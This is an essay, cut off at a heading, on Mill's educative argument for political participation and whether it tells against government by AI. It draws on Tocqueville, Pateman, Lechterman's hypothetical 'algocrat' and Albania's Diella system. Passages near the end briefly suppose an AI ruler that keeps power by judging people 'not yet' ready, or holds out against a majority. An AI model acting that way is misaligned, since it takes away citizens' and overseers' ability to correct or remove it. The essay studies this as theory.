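# The Educative Argument for Political Participation, and Civic Capacity under Automated Rule

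## What is the educative argument, and what is automated rule?

The educative argument for political participation is the claim that taking part in government is valuable because it develops the people who take part. Its best-known source is the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who defended representative government partly because he thought public duties make people more thoughtful and public-spirited. For that reason he rejected even a "good despot", an imagined absolute ruler who governs wisely and justly. In the twentieth century, political theorists known as participatory democrats revived the argument and extended it to the workplace.

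Automated rule is government in which AI systems make the binding decisions rather than only advising the people who make them. Mill's question about a human despot also applies to these systems. If an AI made better political decisions than citizens and their representatives do, what would people lose by no longer deciding?

### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

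1. Taking part in real public decisions develops certain capacities in the people who do it.
2. Those capacities are valuable.
3. Nothing else develops them as well.
4. So participation has a value beyond the decisions it produces.

Premise 1 is a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine. Showing that active citizens know and care more than inactive ones would not establish it, because people who already know and care more may be more likely to take part. The word "real" matters because, on the usual version of the argument, people learn in large part from having to answer for results. A pupil in a mock parliament practises speaking, but her budget decisions don't affect anyone's taxes.

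Premise 3 is easy to overlook because premises 1 and 2 alone give participation some extra value. It matters when somebody proposes a substitute for participation. If schools and sports clubs built the same capacities just as well, a country could hand its decisions to a better decider, keep its schools and clubs, and its people would still learn everything that politics used to teach them.

The conclusion is also fairly modest, because it gives participation a further value but leaves open how large that value is. To conclude that people should govern themselves, a defender has to add that this value makes up for the harm done by worse decisions. If a better decider would save thousands of lives a year through better health policy, those lives are a lot to give up for civic education. The defender can accept the trade-off and argue about its terms, or try to show that the civic capacities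 protect something that good policy cannot replace.

### What the capacities are

Civic capacity is the knowledge, judgment, skills, confidence and public spirit that people need to govern themselves together. Everyday cases show what each part amounts to:

- Knowledge: a tenant knows that the city council, and not her landlord, sets the rubbish collections on her street, and knows which evening the council meets.
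- Judgment: a father on a school board reads a plan to close a school and sees that the savings depend on selling a building that nobody wants to buy.
- Skills: a woman chairs a residents' meeting so that the loudest neighbour does not take up the whole hour and the meeting ends with a decision.
- Confidence: a bus driver speaks at a public hearing because he expects to follow the discussion and expects the officials to respond. Political scientists call this political efficacy. Its internal side is the belief that one can understand and take part in politics, its external side the belief that government responds.
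- Public spirit: a couple without children votes for the tax that pays for the playground.

A person can gain one of these parts without the others. Someone may leave a year of meetings with more confidence but no better judgment, and a town full of such people would not obviously govern itself better. A study that finds a rise in political efficacy therefore supports premise 1 for confidence, but not for the other four parts.

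### What the capacities are good for

Premise 2 calls the capacities valuable, and there are three quite different things they may be valuable for.

The most obvious use of civic capacity is governing well. Citizens with knowledge and judgment pick better representatives, give better verdicts and are harder to fool. But this use requires that people govern. If an AI makes the decisions, and makes them better than even capable citizens would, civic capacity no longer improves them.

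Civic capacities also help people live well outside politics. The woman who learned to chair a meeting can chair one at work, and the father who saw through the school plan can ask a surgeon or a mortgage adviser a hard question. Some philosophers also consider exercising judgment and responsibility part of a good life, whatever the results. Who governs makes no direct difference to these benefits, as long as people still acquire the capacities somewhere.

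The remaining use of civic capacity is to keep or recover control of government. People who want to correct a ruler have to notice that something has gone wrong, agree on what it is, act together, and then run things themselves. Like a ferry passenger's ability to swim, this ability is valuable in an emergency that may never come. Automated rule makes it more important, because nobody can be certain in advance that an AI that governs well will continue to do so. But automated rule also takes away much of the practice people need to maintain the ability.

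### How it differs from a right to a say

The educative argument is instrumental because it values participation for its effects. Instrumentalism holds that a form of government can be justified only by the quality of its results. The educative argument is compatible with this view as long as the condition of the citizens counts as one of those results.

The claim that people have a right to a say is different from the educative argument. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Lechterman sets out two ways of supporting that claim. One appeals to equality. A society of equals has to share political power, because giving some people more power than others sends the message that those people are inherently wiser or worthier of consideration. The other appeals to self-determination. When policies do not come from people's own agency, people may reasonably feel alienated from the world those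 policies create, even if the policies serve their interests.

Neither appeal depends on how voting affects the voter. The educative argument would fail at premise 1 if researchers showed that taking part in politics teaches nothing, and at premise 3 if a year of evening classes taught everything politics does. In either case, people would still have a right to a say.

The educative argument also differs in practice from the argument that people have a right to a say. A fair vote every few years might satisfy that right, even for people who stay at home. But it would do little to develop citizens, as the educative argument requires, because a right does not develop someone who never uses it.

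### Degrees of automation

Governments can use AI in ways that have little in common, and what matters most for the educative argument is who has the last word. There are three degrees:

- Advice: an AI drafts, summarises or recommends, and a person or an assembly decides.
- Rule subject to override: an AI makes the binding decision, and people keep the power to overrule it.
- Rule without override: an AI makes the binding decision, and nobody has the power to overrule it.

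Automated rule includes systems that make decisions, whether or not those decisions can be overridden, but not systems that only advise. Albania's planned AI assistants for members of parliament are an example of advice. According to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a note by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, each of the 83 assistants is to serve one member by transcribing sessions, briefing the member on missed proceedings and suggesting responses in debate. The government expected to have them working by the end of 2026.

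The lines between the degrees are less firm in practice than in law. A member of parliament who reads out every suggested response still has the power to decide, but hardly uses it. Override likewise depends on somebody noticing a bad decision, understanding it well enough to say what is wrong with it, and being confident enough to reverse it. These abilities make up civic capacity, and if they fade, rule subject to override can become close to rule without override, even if the law stays the same.

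Who makes the final decision is also a separate question from whose aims the AI serves. Lechterman discusses the physicist César Hidalgo's proposal to give each citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's inputs, which would negotiate with other citizens' bots to write and approve laws. He also discusses the writer Jamie Susskind's idea of a "data democracy", in which a central system builds a picture of public opinion from the data people generate in daily life, such as their travel, purchases and searches. Susskind's system advises politicians, who use this picture when they legislate. Lechterman notes that if the politicians' only job is to process preferences, a machine might do that more reliably too.

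Both schemes tie the AI to what citizens want, but it is hard to say what that is. Online behaviour may reveal people's vices better than their values, as Lechterman notes, and some preferences that survive reflection are still hateful or self-destructive. He adds that public debate helps people find out what they want, so a system that infers preferences without debate may be measuring ones that are only half-formed.

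### The algocrat

Lechterman's "algocrat" is an imagined AI that rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good, which it forms by analysing everything that exists in digital form, from Confucius to patents and restaurant menus. It corrects for biases in this material using the critical scholarship it also contains. It has data on citizens' preferences, but it decides for itself which are relevant, which deserve weight and how to settle conflicts between them. As described, the algocrat comes closest to rule that no one can override, though an assembly could conceivably keep the power to switch it off.

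Lechterman uses the algocrat to test the standard defences of democracy. Instrumentalists defend democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and bring prosperity. They can object that existing AI is biased, open to hacking and easy for people to manipulate, or that advanced AI might manipulate people. But these are objections to particular machines, and Lechterman argues that once engineers had fixed these problems, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing political decisions to AI as a moral obligation.

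The argument from equality may be no stronger. Being ruled by an AI need not make anyone a social inferior, because an AI ruler is not a member of society who enjoys privileges and looks down on the rest. The argument from self-determination is stronger, since people could not see a world governed by an AI as their own making. But Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much self-determination matters, and expects that many people would give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

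Lechterman's conclusion about the instrumentalist holds if the only results that count are policies and their consequences. The educative argument adds the effect of governing on citizens themselves. If ceasing to govern changes them for the worse, the instrumentalist has to count that against the algocrat too. Whether the harm is large enough to matter depends on the premises above, and mostly on questions of fact.

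### How far practice has gone

No government has installed anything like an algocrat. People most often cite Diella, an Albanian system with the title of minister, as a first step. It began as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's online portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a place in his cabinet and said it would manage and award all public tenders, the contests in which private companies bid for government contracts, making them "100% free of corruption" (Reuters, 2025). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota took the announcement at face value in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, calling Albania the first country to take a real step toward government by algorithm.

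Diella's role turned out to be much smaller. When the new parliament met on 18 September 2025, an avatar in traditional costume told lawmakers in a recorded address, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," according to the German broadcaster DW. A decree the next day made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded that Diella was not really part of the government. The article places Diella in a line of publicity ventures. The earliest was a 2017 campaign to put a Russian virtual assistant, Alisa, on the presidential ballot, though its organiser seems never to have tried to submit the candidacy.

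A year after the appointment, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, cited an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that found Diella's role in tenders still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the system was still in development and that those in charge had only just finished its technical specifications. Nobody had named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken that question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion that its managers had rigged tenders for a criminal group. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella to do this.

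In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and a second AI system, Gjoni, which is to join Diella and focus on a range of procurement processes. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported on Gjoni for the Albanian public broadcaster on 17 November. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and work on setting up the new system was only beginning. Both tasks are advisory. Rama also dropped part of the original idea. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that the process would not stay closed off on Diella's screen, contrary to the first announcement, and that anyone with concerns would be able to check it by hand. Being able to inspect a decision does not give a losing bidder the power to overrule it, and in these remarks Rama did not say who,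 if anyone, would have that power.

The public seems more open to automated rule than governments have been. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed people in several countries, and Lechterman reports that 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 per cent in China, 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. The survey predated ChatGPT, so most respondents had little experience of such systems. More recently, the Collective Intelligence Project ran three rounds of surveys between March and August 2025. Schmidt and Sorota report that in each round people believed AI chatbots could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Schmidt and Sorota give no percentages and do not quote the question.

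These answers are weak evidence that people want automated rule. "Some politicians" could mean one seat or nearly all of them, and the 2021 question, as reported, doesn't specify whether voters could later remove the AI. Schmidt and Sorota themselves link the trust in chatbots to discontent, noting that most adults across 12 high-income countries are dissatisfied with how their democracy works. Someone who prefers a chatbot to the current parliament may mainly be expressing dissatisfaction with that parliament.

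### Does AI decide political questions better?

Surveys show what people expect of AI, and Diella has not yet done the work that would test those expectations. Finding out whether AI makes better political decisions therefore requires another method, and the first difficulty is defining "better".

A regional government deciding whether to close a small rural hospital and spend the money on a large one in the city has to predict how many patients the larger hospital would save and how much longer ambulances from the villages would take. An AI may well be better at this than any official, and a forecasting contest is a fair test of it, because the forecasts can eventually be checked against the facts. The government also has to weigh the predicted effects against each other. Suppose the closure saves more lives overall but leaves the villagers in greater danger than before. No later event will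 show whether that was a fair exchange, so even a long record of accurate forecasts doesn't test how well an AI does this weighing.

An AI that optimises needs a goal function, a formula that scores outcomes. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise for. They also doubt that a single scale suits social questions, and warn that data-driven government favours what it can measure over things like friendship, trust and freedom. They think automation works well in production and logistics but less well where human agency matters.

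Schmidt and Sorota make the stronger claim that algorithms "can't decide between competing values". Taken literally, this is doubtful. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether to close the hospital and get an answer with reasons, and the algocrat is by definition a machine that makes such choices. But there is no agreed way to tell whether its choices are better than those of a parliament or a jury.

Researchers have begun to test AI on something closer to political judgment. Pournaras and colleagues describe work by Veri and others that examines whether language models can hold a consistent view of the arguments in a discussion, weigh trade-offs and anticipate objections. The test partly assesses whether a model's justifications for its conclusions align with those of human deliberators. It can therefore show that a model reasons about as well as a group of citizens, but it is poorly suited to showing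 that the model reasons better, because a better model would lose marks wherever its justifications differed from theirs.

Parliaments have no agreed goal function either, and their predictions are often wrong too, so these problems don't by themselves favour human rulers. A supporter of AI government can fairly argue that a machine with better forecasts than a minister's, and values no worse, would be an improvement. But people disagree about which values are no worse than a minister's, and they use politics to settle disagreements of this kind.

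## What did Mill argue, and why did he reject even a good despot?

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagines a despot who gets everything right, and still objects to absolute rule because of what it would do to the people living under it. He bases this objection on a general view of how to judge governments.

### Two tests of a government

Mill was a utilitarian, so he judged institutions by how much they add to human well-being. But well-being is too broad and varied to be a direct test of a constitution. He therefore looked for the causes of good government, and thought the most important was the qualities of the people. For example, rules of court procedure achieve little if witnesses generally lie and judges take bribes, and wide suffrage achieves little if voters pick whichever candidate spends the most money.

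This gives him two tests:

- How well does a government use the good qualities people already have? Sound methods of choosing judges, for example, bring a society's honesty and intelligence to bear on its trials.
- How far does it improve those qualities? Mill counts moral and intellectual qualities here, and also "active" ones such as energy and initiative.

In *The Arguments of On Liberty*, Turner (2020) calls these the organizational and educative aims and notes that Mill puts the educative aim first. Mill says that people may forgive a government almost any other fault compatible with progress if it helps them take the next step in their development.

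Mill cares so much about improving people's qualities for two reasons. Better qualities are good for the people who have them, and they also drive the machinery of government, which "does not act of itself" but has to be worked by ordinary people. Under automated rule, much of that machinery could run without them, so the second reason would lose most of its force, though the first would still hold.

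The two tests also overlap, which helps the defender of automated rule. Mill thinks institutions can do nothing more effective to improve a people than their direct work. Just laws and honest courts improve the people who live under them, and an AI that governed well would presumably do the same. But he considers this only one influence among several. He adds that the best way to collect taxes or run a court is much the same under any constitution, so forms of government differ most in how they train the people.

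Mill thinks popular government also does best on the first test. People's rights are safe only when they are able and disposed to stand up for them, and a country prospers more when more of its people put their energies into it. He believed that the Parliament of his day meant well by working men, who had no part in it, but that its members hardly ever looked at a question such as strikes as a working man would. These arguments concern the quality of decisions, and Mill gives them up when he imagines a perfect despot, so his case then rests on the second test alone.

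### How public business teaches

Mill never lists the ways in which taking part develops people, but he describes at least five.

Mill first argues that people think hard only when they expect something practical to come of it, except for a few in each generation who enjoy thinking for its own sake. He compares people without a vote to the audience in a courtroom. The jurors have to follow the evidence because the verdict depends on them, while the audience can let its attention wander. People with no part in public affairs may still learn something about them, but their knowledge is like that of someone who has learned about a trade without ever handling a tool.

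Public duties also make people weigh interests that are not their own. Mill thought that most work is routine done for a living, and that it seldom leads anyone's thoughts beyond himself and his family. Suppose a grocer joins the board that sets the local tax for poor relief. He pays the tax himself, but he now also has to consider the families who depend on the relief, and to defend his view with reasons that the other members can accept. Mill writes that a man who does such work comes "to feel himself one of the public", and he calls the work a "school of public spirit". Without it, he argues, people think they owe society nothing except obedience, and they see their neighbours only as rivals because they never share a task with them.

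Mill thinks people care about their country because they act for it, more than the reverse, and that people who are given no part in its business will not care about it. Even affection within a family, he says, depends on what its members do for one another.

A fourth way of learning is to work beside people with more experience. The grocer sits with members who are used to public business and can show him how to think about it. Mill insists that a local board, like a school, needs teachers. Without able members, it can end up pursuing its members' private interests and become "a school of evil". He therefore wanted one council for the whole town instead of separate paving boards and drainage commissions, on which able people would not bother to sit.

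Finally, taking part forms an active character. Mill contrasts people who put up with their circumstances with people who try to change them. He thinks the active kind develops where citizens can dissent from a rule and work to change it. People stop trying when they are certain they will fail, and that certainty deters them more than any disapproval. Mill supports this partly with sweeping remarks about the envy of "Orientals" and southern Europeans. Those remarks are prejudice rather than evidence, but the point about hopeless effort does not depend on them.

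Responsibility matters in nearly all of this, so people learn more from some kinds of participation than from others. Mill writes that reading newspapers and going to public meetings give practice in thinking without the responsibility of acting, and that for most people this means little more than adopting somebody else's thoughts. He therefore considers local bodies, where many citizens hold office in turn, the chief instrument of public education. A vote gives people a reason to follow political discussion, and he expects a good deal from that, but voters do not have to carry anything out. His argument therefore supports juries and local offices more strongly than it supports national elections. He favours representative government for a large country because most people can personally take part in only a very small share of its public business.

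Mill's evidence is thin by modern standards because he had only impressions to go on. He credits the popular courts and assembly of ancient Athens with raising ordinary citizens above any comparable mass of people since, and cites the quality of the speeches addressed to them as proof. But the surviving speeches are the work of exceptional speakers and are weaker evidence about their listeners. Mill also says that jury service and parish office make lower-middle-class Englishmen "very different beings" from men who have only copied documents or served in a shop. But the men who filled parish offices may have differed from the rest before they took them up. Researchers have since studied jurors with better methods.

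### Tocqueville's juries and townships

Mill's main source of evidence was Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who travelled in the United States in the early 1830s and described its politics in *Democracy in America*. Mill cited the whole book in reply to readers who thought it fanciful that voting could educate labourers.

In *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, Tocqueville calls the jury a "gratuitous public school ever open", where jurors learn their rights and come into daily contact with learned people. Attending to affairs that are not exclusively their own makes them less egotistical, and they get used to taking responsibility for what they do. He considers the jury's effect on a people's judgment its greatest advantage. A jury could educate its members in this way even if it reached the wrong verdict.

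Tocqueville found another such school in the New England township, a small unit of local government whose voters met to settle its business and choose its officers. He writes that in Massachusetts the township was the mainspring of public administration and the common centre of citizens' interests and affections. In states where knowledge was less widespread, it played a smaller part and offered less assurance of wise administration. This observation fits Mill's argument less well than it first appears to, because Tocqueville treats the spread of knowledge as the cause of good township government, whereas Mill's argument requires self-government to spread knowledge. Both may be true, but a visitor who sees capable citizens running lively townships can't tell how much each process contributed.

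Tocqueville thought local offices also helped keep the national majority from becoming tyrannical, because the majority had to rely on town and county magistrates to carry out its decisions. The people who learned from running a township could therefore obstruct a bad order.

According to Cicalese, in *Centralisation y Liberty*, Mill started out as a follower of the reformer Jeremy Bentham and favoured centralisation. In dialogue with Tocqueville, he came to hold that a people learns to be free through everyday experience. In a passage that the Center for New Economics reproduces, he settled on the rule of spreading power as widely as efficiency allows while gathering information at the centre and distributing it from there. His model was New England, where local people chose their own officers, but he added a central department to supervise those officers.

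An introduction to Mill's review of *Democracy in America* describes Mill as much more confident than Tocqueville that democracy could produce the leaders it needed. Mill did think American political life was a school "from which the ablest teachers are excluded", because voters kept the best minds out of office. He hoped proportional representation would bring such people into the British Parliament.

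### The good despot, step by step

Mill rejects the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if only one could be sure of a good despot, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". For the sake of argument, he grants that the despot would pass good laws, appoint the best people, see justice done and keep taxes light and fair. He notes that this is a large concession. The despot would need detailed knowledge of every branch of government in every district, with only twenty-four hours in his day. Otherwise he would need to find many honest and able officials, and a few outstanding people fit to supervise them. Even if he could do this, Mill argues, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of a "mentally passive people".

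Mill says this passivity follows from the idea of absolute power. Only the despot has any say in the nation's affairs, so nobody else has a use for thoughts about them. People would still use their intelligence to run their farms and households, a few scholars would pursue science, and officials would learn some rules of administration. But the public would know little about anything greater and care even less. Their feelings would narrow along with their activity. Even religion would shrink to each believer's interest in his own salvation. In the end people would care only about material comfort and, once they had that, amusement. Mill thinks the nation would then decline, and quite possibly be conquered by a more energetic people.

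Only half of Mill's claim about passivity is true by definition. People under absolute power do not decide, but they may still think. A subject who has no say over whether her country goes to war can read about the war, argue about it and form a view. Whether many people would make the effort is a psychological question, and the answer depends on whether Mill is right that most people need a practical use for their thoughts. His prediction of decline also needs historical evidence, but he offers little beyond a general appeal to history.

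Mill then considers whether the despot might avoid these effects by allowing a free press, letting towns run their own affairs, and even consulting an elected council, while keeping the final power for himself. Mill admits that this would remove much of the harm, because people would again have reasons to think about public business. But they would form their own opinions, and sooner or later the majority would oppose something the despot wanted. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king and cease to be a despot. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition by force or live in permanent conflict with the nation, which Mill expected him to lose. Meanwhile, the people would know that he could take back their liberties whenever he liked.

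Alternatively, the despot might educate his people directly. Mill says this would be the best excuse for despotism, provided the education were real. But real education makes people want to control their own actions, so a good despot who teaches his people well is preparing them to demand his power. Mill's example is the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whose Jesuit teachers had not meant to produce critics of authority.

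The same example is also a problem for the first half of Mill's argument. The French philosophers thought about politics even though they lived under an absolute monarchy. Mill can class them among the few who think for the sake of thinking, but they also had readers, who perhaps hoped that the monarchy might one day change. That hope would give the readers the practical motive Mill requires. If so, people become passive less because of despotism itself than because they believe it will last.

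Mill concludes that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, for two reasons. First, a bad despot may leave people alone once he has satisfied his own wants, but a good one insists on doing their business for them because he can do it better. Mill cites Colbert, the French minister whose regulations bound manufacturers to fixed processes. Second, mild rule saps people's energy without giving them cause to rebel. Mill thought Augustus had prepared the Romans for Tiberius in this way. Tocqueville had also warned of a mild despotism.

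### Which steps need a human despot?

Some steps in Mill's argument concern the limits of a king, and others concern the people the king rules. A king has only so many hours in a day, but an AI such as the algocrat would have no such limit. Mill's argument does not depend on this limit, since he himself grants that a despot could overcome it.

An AI ruler would make its subjects passive for the same reason a king would. Villagers who have no influence over whether their hospital closes have little reason to study the plan. The effect might be stronger under an AI. A king needs officials, and Mill notes that people training for the bureaucracy would at least learn something about administration. If an AI also did the officials' work, subjects would lose that training, and ambitious ones would lose the hope of rising to a post where their ideas counted.

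Mill says that rulers who answer to nobody need their subjects to be passive. He adds that subjection makes people passive even when the ruler has no wish to repress them, because they can see that their efforts would achieve nothing. An AI might have no interest in its own power, and so no selfish motive for censorship, but that would not give anyone a reason to take part.

Mill's argument about free opinion applies only partly to an AI ruler. An AI that gave way whenever a settled majority opposed it would be governing subject to override, not as an absolute ruler, just as Mill's despot becomes a constitutional king if he yields. If the AI did not give way, Mill's prediction that the people would win would be much less reliable. A king depends on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, many of whom share the public's anger. An AI that needed fewer human helpers could hold out longer, though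 the people might also be able to switch it off.

Mill hardly considers the possibility that the ruler might persuade most people. If an AI ruler did this by giving reasons that citizens examined for themselves, they would be thinking about public affairs, and Mill's complaint would be weaker. But if citizens merely learned that the AI was usually right, public opinion would become the "mere echo of the government" that he feared.

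The argument from education depends on how education changes the people who are ruled, so it applies to an AI ruler as well. It is less certain than Mill suggests, because educated people willingly leave many decisions to others, such as the design of bridges to engineers, and they might come to see government in the same way. About half the Europeans in the IE University survey supported replacing some politicians with AI, and most Europeans have had years of schooling. Mill could answer that he didn't mean schooling that leaves people content to be ruled. But if he counts people as educated only when they demand self-government, his claim that education produces this demand is true by definition and can't be used to predict what people will do.

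### Experts, extra votes and emergencies

Mill opposed despotism, but he wanted experts to have a large role in government. He thought a popular assembly "radically unfit" to govern, and proposed that a commission of skilled legislators draft the laws. Parliament would pass a bill, reject it or send it back. It would also watch the government and remove ministers who abused their trust. An AI that drafted bills for a parliament to accept or refuse would fit into this scheme quite easily.

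He also thought experts needed outside pressure for their own good. Bureaucracies accumulate experience, but Mill says they die of routine, because their members go on doing what they were taught after it has stopped working. His example of the remedy is Rowland Hill, whose reforms the Post Office resisted until a popular government installed him there. An AI need not be bound by routine in the same way, but it could still keep pursuing a badly chosen aim, and somebody outside it would have to notice.

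Mill wanted to weight votes as well. He argued that everyone should have a voice, but not an equal one, because when two people share an interest and disagree, the wiser judgment deserves more weight. Since nobody can reliably rank individuals, he proposed giving extra votes based on occupation and education, to employers, foremen, bankers, graduates and members of the professions. Poor people could earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. But he insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote the rest of the community.

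Plural voting is a step towards epistocracy, or rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, but Mill's limit on extra votes keeps him well short of it. His principle might give an AI with better judgment than citizens a claim to extra weight, although he was writing about partners who both have a stake in the matter, and an AI may have none. Even then, the AI could never have enough weight under his limit to overrule everyone else.

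Mill's scheme of unequal votes is hard to reconcile with his own account of how participation educates. He defends the scheme partly as a lesson, because he thinks a constitution should not teach citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. Yet in the same book he writes that freedom strengthens character most when a person is, or expects to become, "a citizen as fully privileged as any other". He would also have denied the vote to people who could not read, paid no taxes or received poor relief. Many of them were labourers with few other occasions to think about public affairs, and he had said that such labourers most needed the education.

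Mill allows a free people to give a dictator absolute power in an emergency, as some ancient states did, but only for a limited time and only if he uses all of that power to remove whatever keeps them from being free. Skill as a ruler isn't enough to justify him. An AI that took control during a disaster would have to meet the same conditions, and a record of excellent decisions would not entitle it to stay.

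### Despotism over the "unready", and the despot who leaves

Mill's largest exception covers whole peoples. He believed that societies pass through stages and that the best government at each stage prepares a society for the next. He thought that a people that had never lived under law first had to learn obedience, and that only an absolute ruler could teach it. Mill extended the exception to foreign rule, which he thought could carry a people "rapidly through several stages of progress". He spent much of his career at the East India Company, the trading company that governed much of India until 1858, and he defended its rule in this book. He therefore thought that a form of government that would sap the energy of the English was suitable for Indians.

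Scholars disagree about how badly this damages his theory. Mehta accuses him of putting progress above consent and overlooking exploitation, while Pitts says that he avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. The political theorists Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), report these criticisms and answer that Mill had a more careful theory than his critics allow. On their reading, despotism is legitimate for him only if it works towards its own end. They reconstruct the process in stages:

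1. An absolute ruler teaches obedience and steady work.
2. The ruler replaces personal commands with general laws and gives peasants secure land at a fixed rent. Because the peasants keep whatever they grow beyond the rent, they learn to plan, save and control themselves.
3. The ruler sides with the people against local lords, which teaches them to resist oppression. By drawing them into the affairs of the whole country, he also teaches them to think beyond their village.
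4. The ruler calls representatives into council. At first they only advise, but they take what they learn home with them, and the council can later become a real legislature.

The second stage is partly Chiu and Taylor's own work. Mill's example in *Considerations* was the Jesuit settlements in Paraguay. Chiu and Taylor find this example unpromising, so they use peasant landholding from his *Principles of Political Economy* instead. The general pattern is still Mill's. He warned that a government can carry a people through one stage in a way that leaves them unfit for the next, and he thought this had happened in ancient Egypt and in China.

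Mill never adequately explains why a despot would do any of this. Chiu and Taylor find three partial answers. Rivalry may push a ruler into it, as when a king needs the people's help against the nobles and has to give them some power in return. Foreign rulers may bring more skill and security than local ones, but that gives them no reason to leave. So Mill relies on professional administrators, selected by examination and shielded from British party politics. Chiu and Taylor object that examinations select for intellect, and that Mill gives no good reason to expect clever officials to be disinterested. They also note that in *The Subjection of Women* Mill regarded power over dependants as a source of vice, even in marriage, where there is often some affection.

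British rule in India supports this doubt. In Bengal, British administrators mistook the zemindars, a hereditary class of rent collectors, for English-style landowners and gave them the land. Chiu and Taylor cite Mill's judgment that the new landlords did nothing to improve their estates. He blamed the administrators' mistake on the inability of ordinary minds to imagine a society unlike their own. The administrators had meant to improve the peasants' position, so their failure here was one of understanding. Parliament had also already abolished the East India Company's authority by the time Mill praised the Company's independence from Parliament.

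An AI ruler would change the problem of motive without removing it. Its builders might give it the aim of preparing people to govern and then standing aside, and it would have no pride or salary to protect. But the builders, or whoever controlled them, would have to want that outcome. Somebody would also have to judge when the people were ready. If the ruler did, it could keep answering "not yet" out of self-interest, or sincerely misread the people, as the British did in Bengal.

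Mill's exception would not justify automated rule over existing democracies, even if a very capable AI surpassed their citizens as much as he thought the British surpassed Indians. Chiu and Taylor report that in *On Liberty*, despotism loses its justification once people can improve through free and equal discussion. Citizens who already argue about their laws and change them have reached that point, and the arrival of a wiser ruler would not take that ability away.

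## What did participatory democrats add, and does the workplace bear them out?

Mill looked for political education mainly in juries and local offices, which reach only some citizens. In the 1960s and 1970s, participatory democrats turned to the workplace because it would reach nearly everyone. The political theorist Carole Pateman gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She made a prediction about ordinary workers that researchers have been testing ever since.

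### Democracy as a contest between leaders

By the middle of the twentieth century, many political scientists distrusted mass participation. Pateman traces this partly to the Weimar Republic, which had high rates of participation and still collapsed into fascism, and to post-war totalitarian regimes, which rested on mass participation backed by intimidation. Large surveys then showed that most citizens took little interest in politics. Interest was lowest among people of low income and status, who were also the most likely to hold authoritarian attitudes.

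The economist Joseph Schumpeter had already proposed a theory that fitted these findings. In the early 1940s he described democracy as a method of choosing leaders, in which politicians compete for votes and the winners govern. Teorell notes in *Political participation and three theories of democracy* that this leaves citizens little to do except vote their leaders out of office. Schumpeter also denied that the method requires citizens to have a democratic character. According to Lafferty (1975), in an article also called *Participation and Democratic Theory*, later writers added that interest groups look after people between elections, that most people would rather spend their time on family and recreation, and that too much participation leads to chaos. On this view, apathy helps keep a democracy stable.

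If that is right, most people would lose little civic education under automated rule, because they get little from politics now. They would lose the power to dismiss their rulers, but that is a separate objection.

Pateman replied that these writers had taken apathy for granted without asking what caused it. If most people were apathetic by nature, apathy should be about equally common in every class. The surveys found it concentrated among people with low status, who also tended to feel politically powerless. She suggested that institutions had taught them to feel that way. Someone who takes orders all day at work has little reason to think her opinion counts in politics. The survey pattern is a good reason to look at institutions, but it doesn't show that authority at work is the cause. People with low status also tend to have less schooling and less money, and either could keep them out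 of politics.

### A system that sustains itself

Pateman drew on three earlier writers. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher, described an ideal community whose members impose on each other only conditions they would accept for themselves. She took from him the idea that how an institution distributes authority shapes its members' character. She took from Mill his account of how public duties teach, and his suggestion that democratic principles apply outside government. She took the application to industry from G. D. H. Cole, an English socialist writer of the early twentieth century. Cole saw society as a set of associations, each with its own function. He wanted ordinary people to take a constant part in running the associations that directly concern them, because they have the best chance of understanding those. A railway signalman, for example, knows which junction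 is dangerous even if he knows little about tariffs.

The main function of participation, Pateman concluded, is educative "in the very widest sense". It gives people practice in democratic procedures, and it also changes them psychologically, above all by raising their political efficacy. People "learn to participate by participating", so the process feeds itself:

1. Workers get a share in decisions, for example about shifts in a bakery.
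2. They gain practice in arguing and settling things, and come to believe that they can affect what happens.
3. They take part more, in the bakery and outside it.
4. This gives them further practice, and the cycle repeats.

A participatory system therefore has no special problem of stability, because it develops the kind of citizen it needs. It produces both decisions and more capable people, who then contribute more to it.

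The philosopher Arnold Kaufman coined the phrase "participatory democracy" before the book was published. In 1960 he defended participation for its contribution to "the development of human powers of thought, feeling and action". Mansbridge writes in *Practice–Thought–Practice* that Kaufman worked with University of Michigan students who helped write the Port Huron Statement, a manifesto of the American student left that brought the phrase into general use.

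Lafferty objected that the core of this theory is a tautology, because it holds that a participatory system depends on participatory people, and that such people develop best in a participatory system. But these are two causal claims, and either could be false. Workers might gain confidence from running a bakery and never use it elsewhere, or they might use it elsewhere and learn nothing more from doing so. The mutual dependence does create the practical problem of how a society with neither the system nor the people could begin.

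Lafferty also asked what about taking part changes people. It could be practice in arguing, responsibility for results, or simply being listened to. The answer matters because a ruler can listen to people without letting them decide.

### What counts as a say

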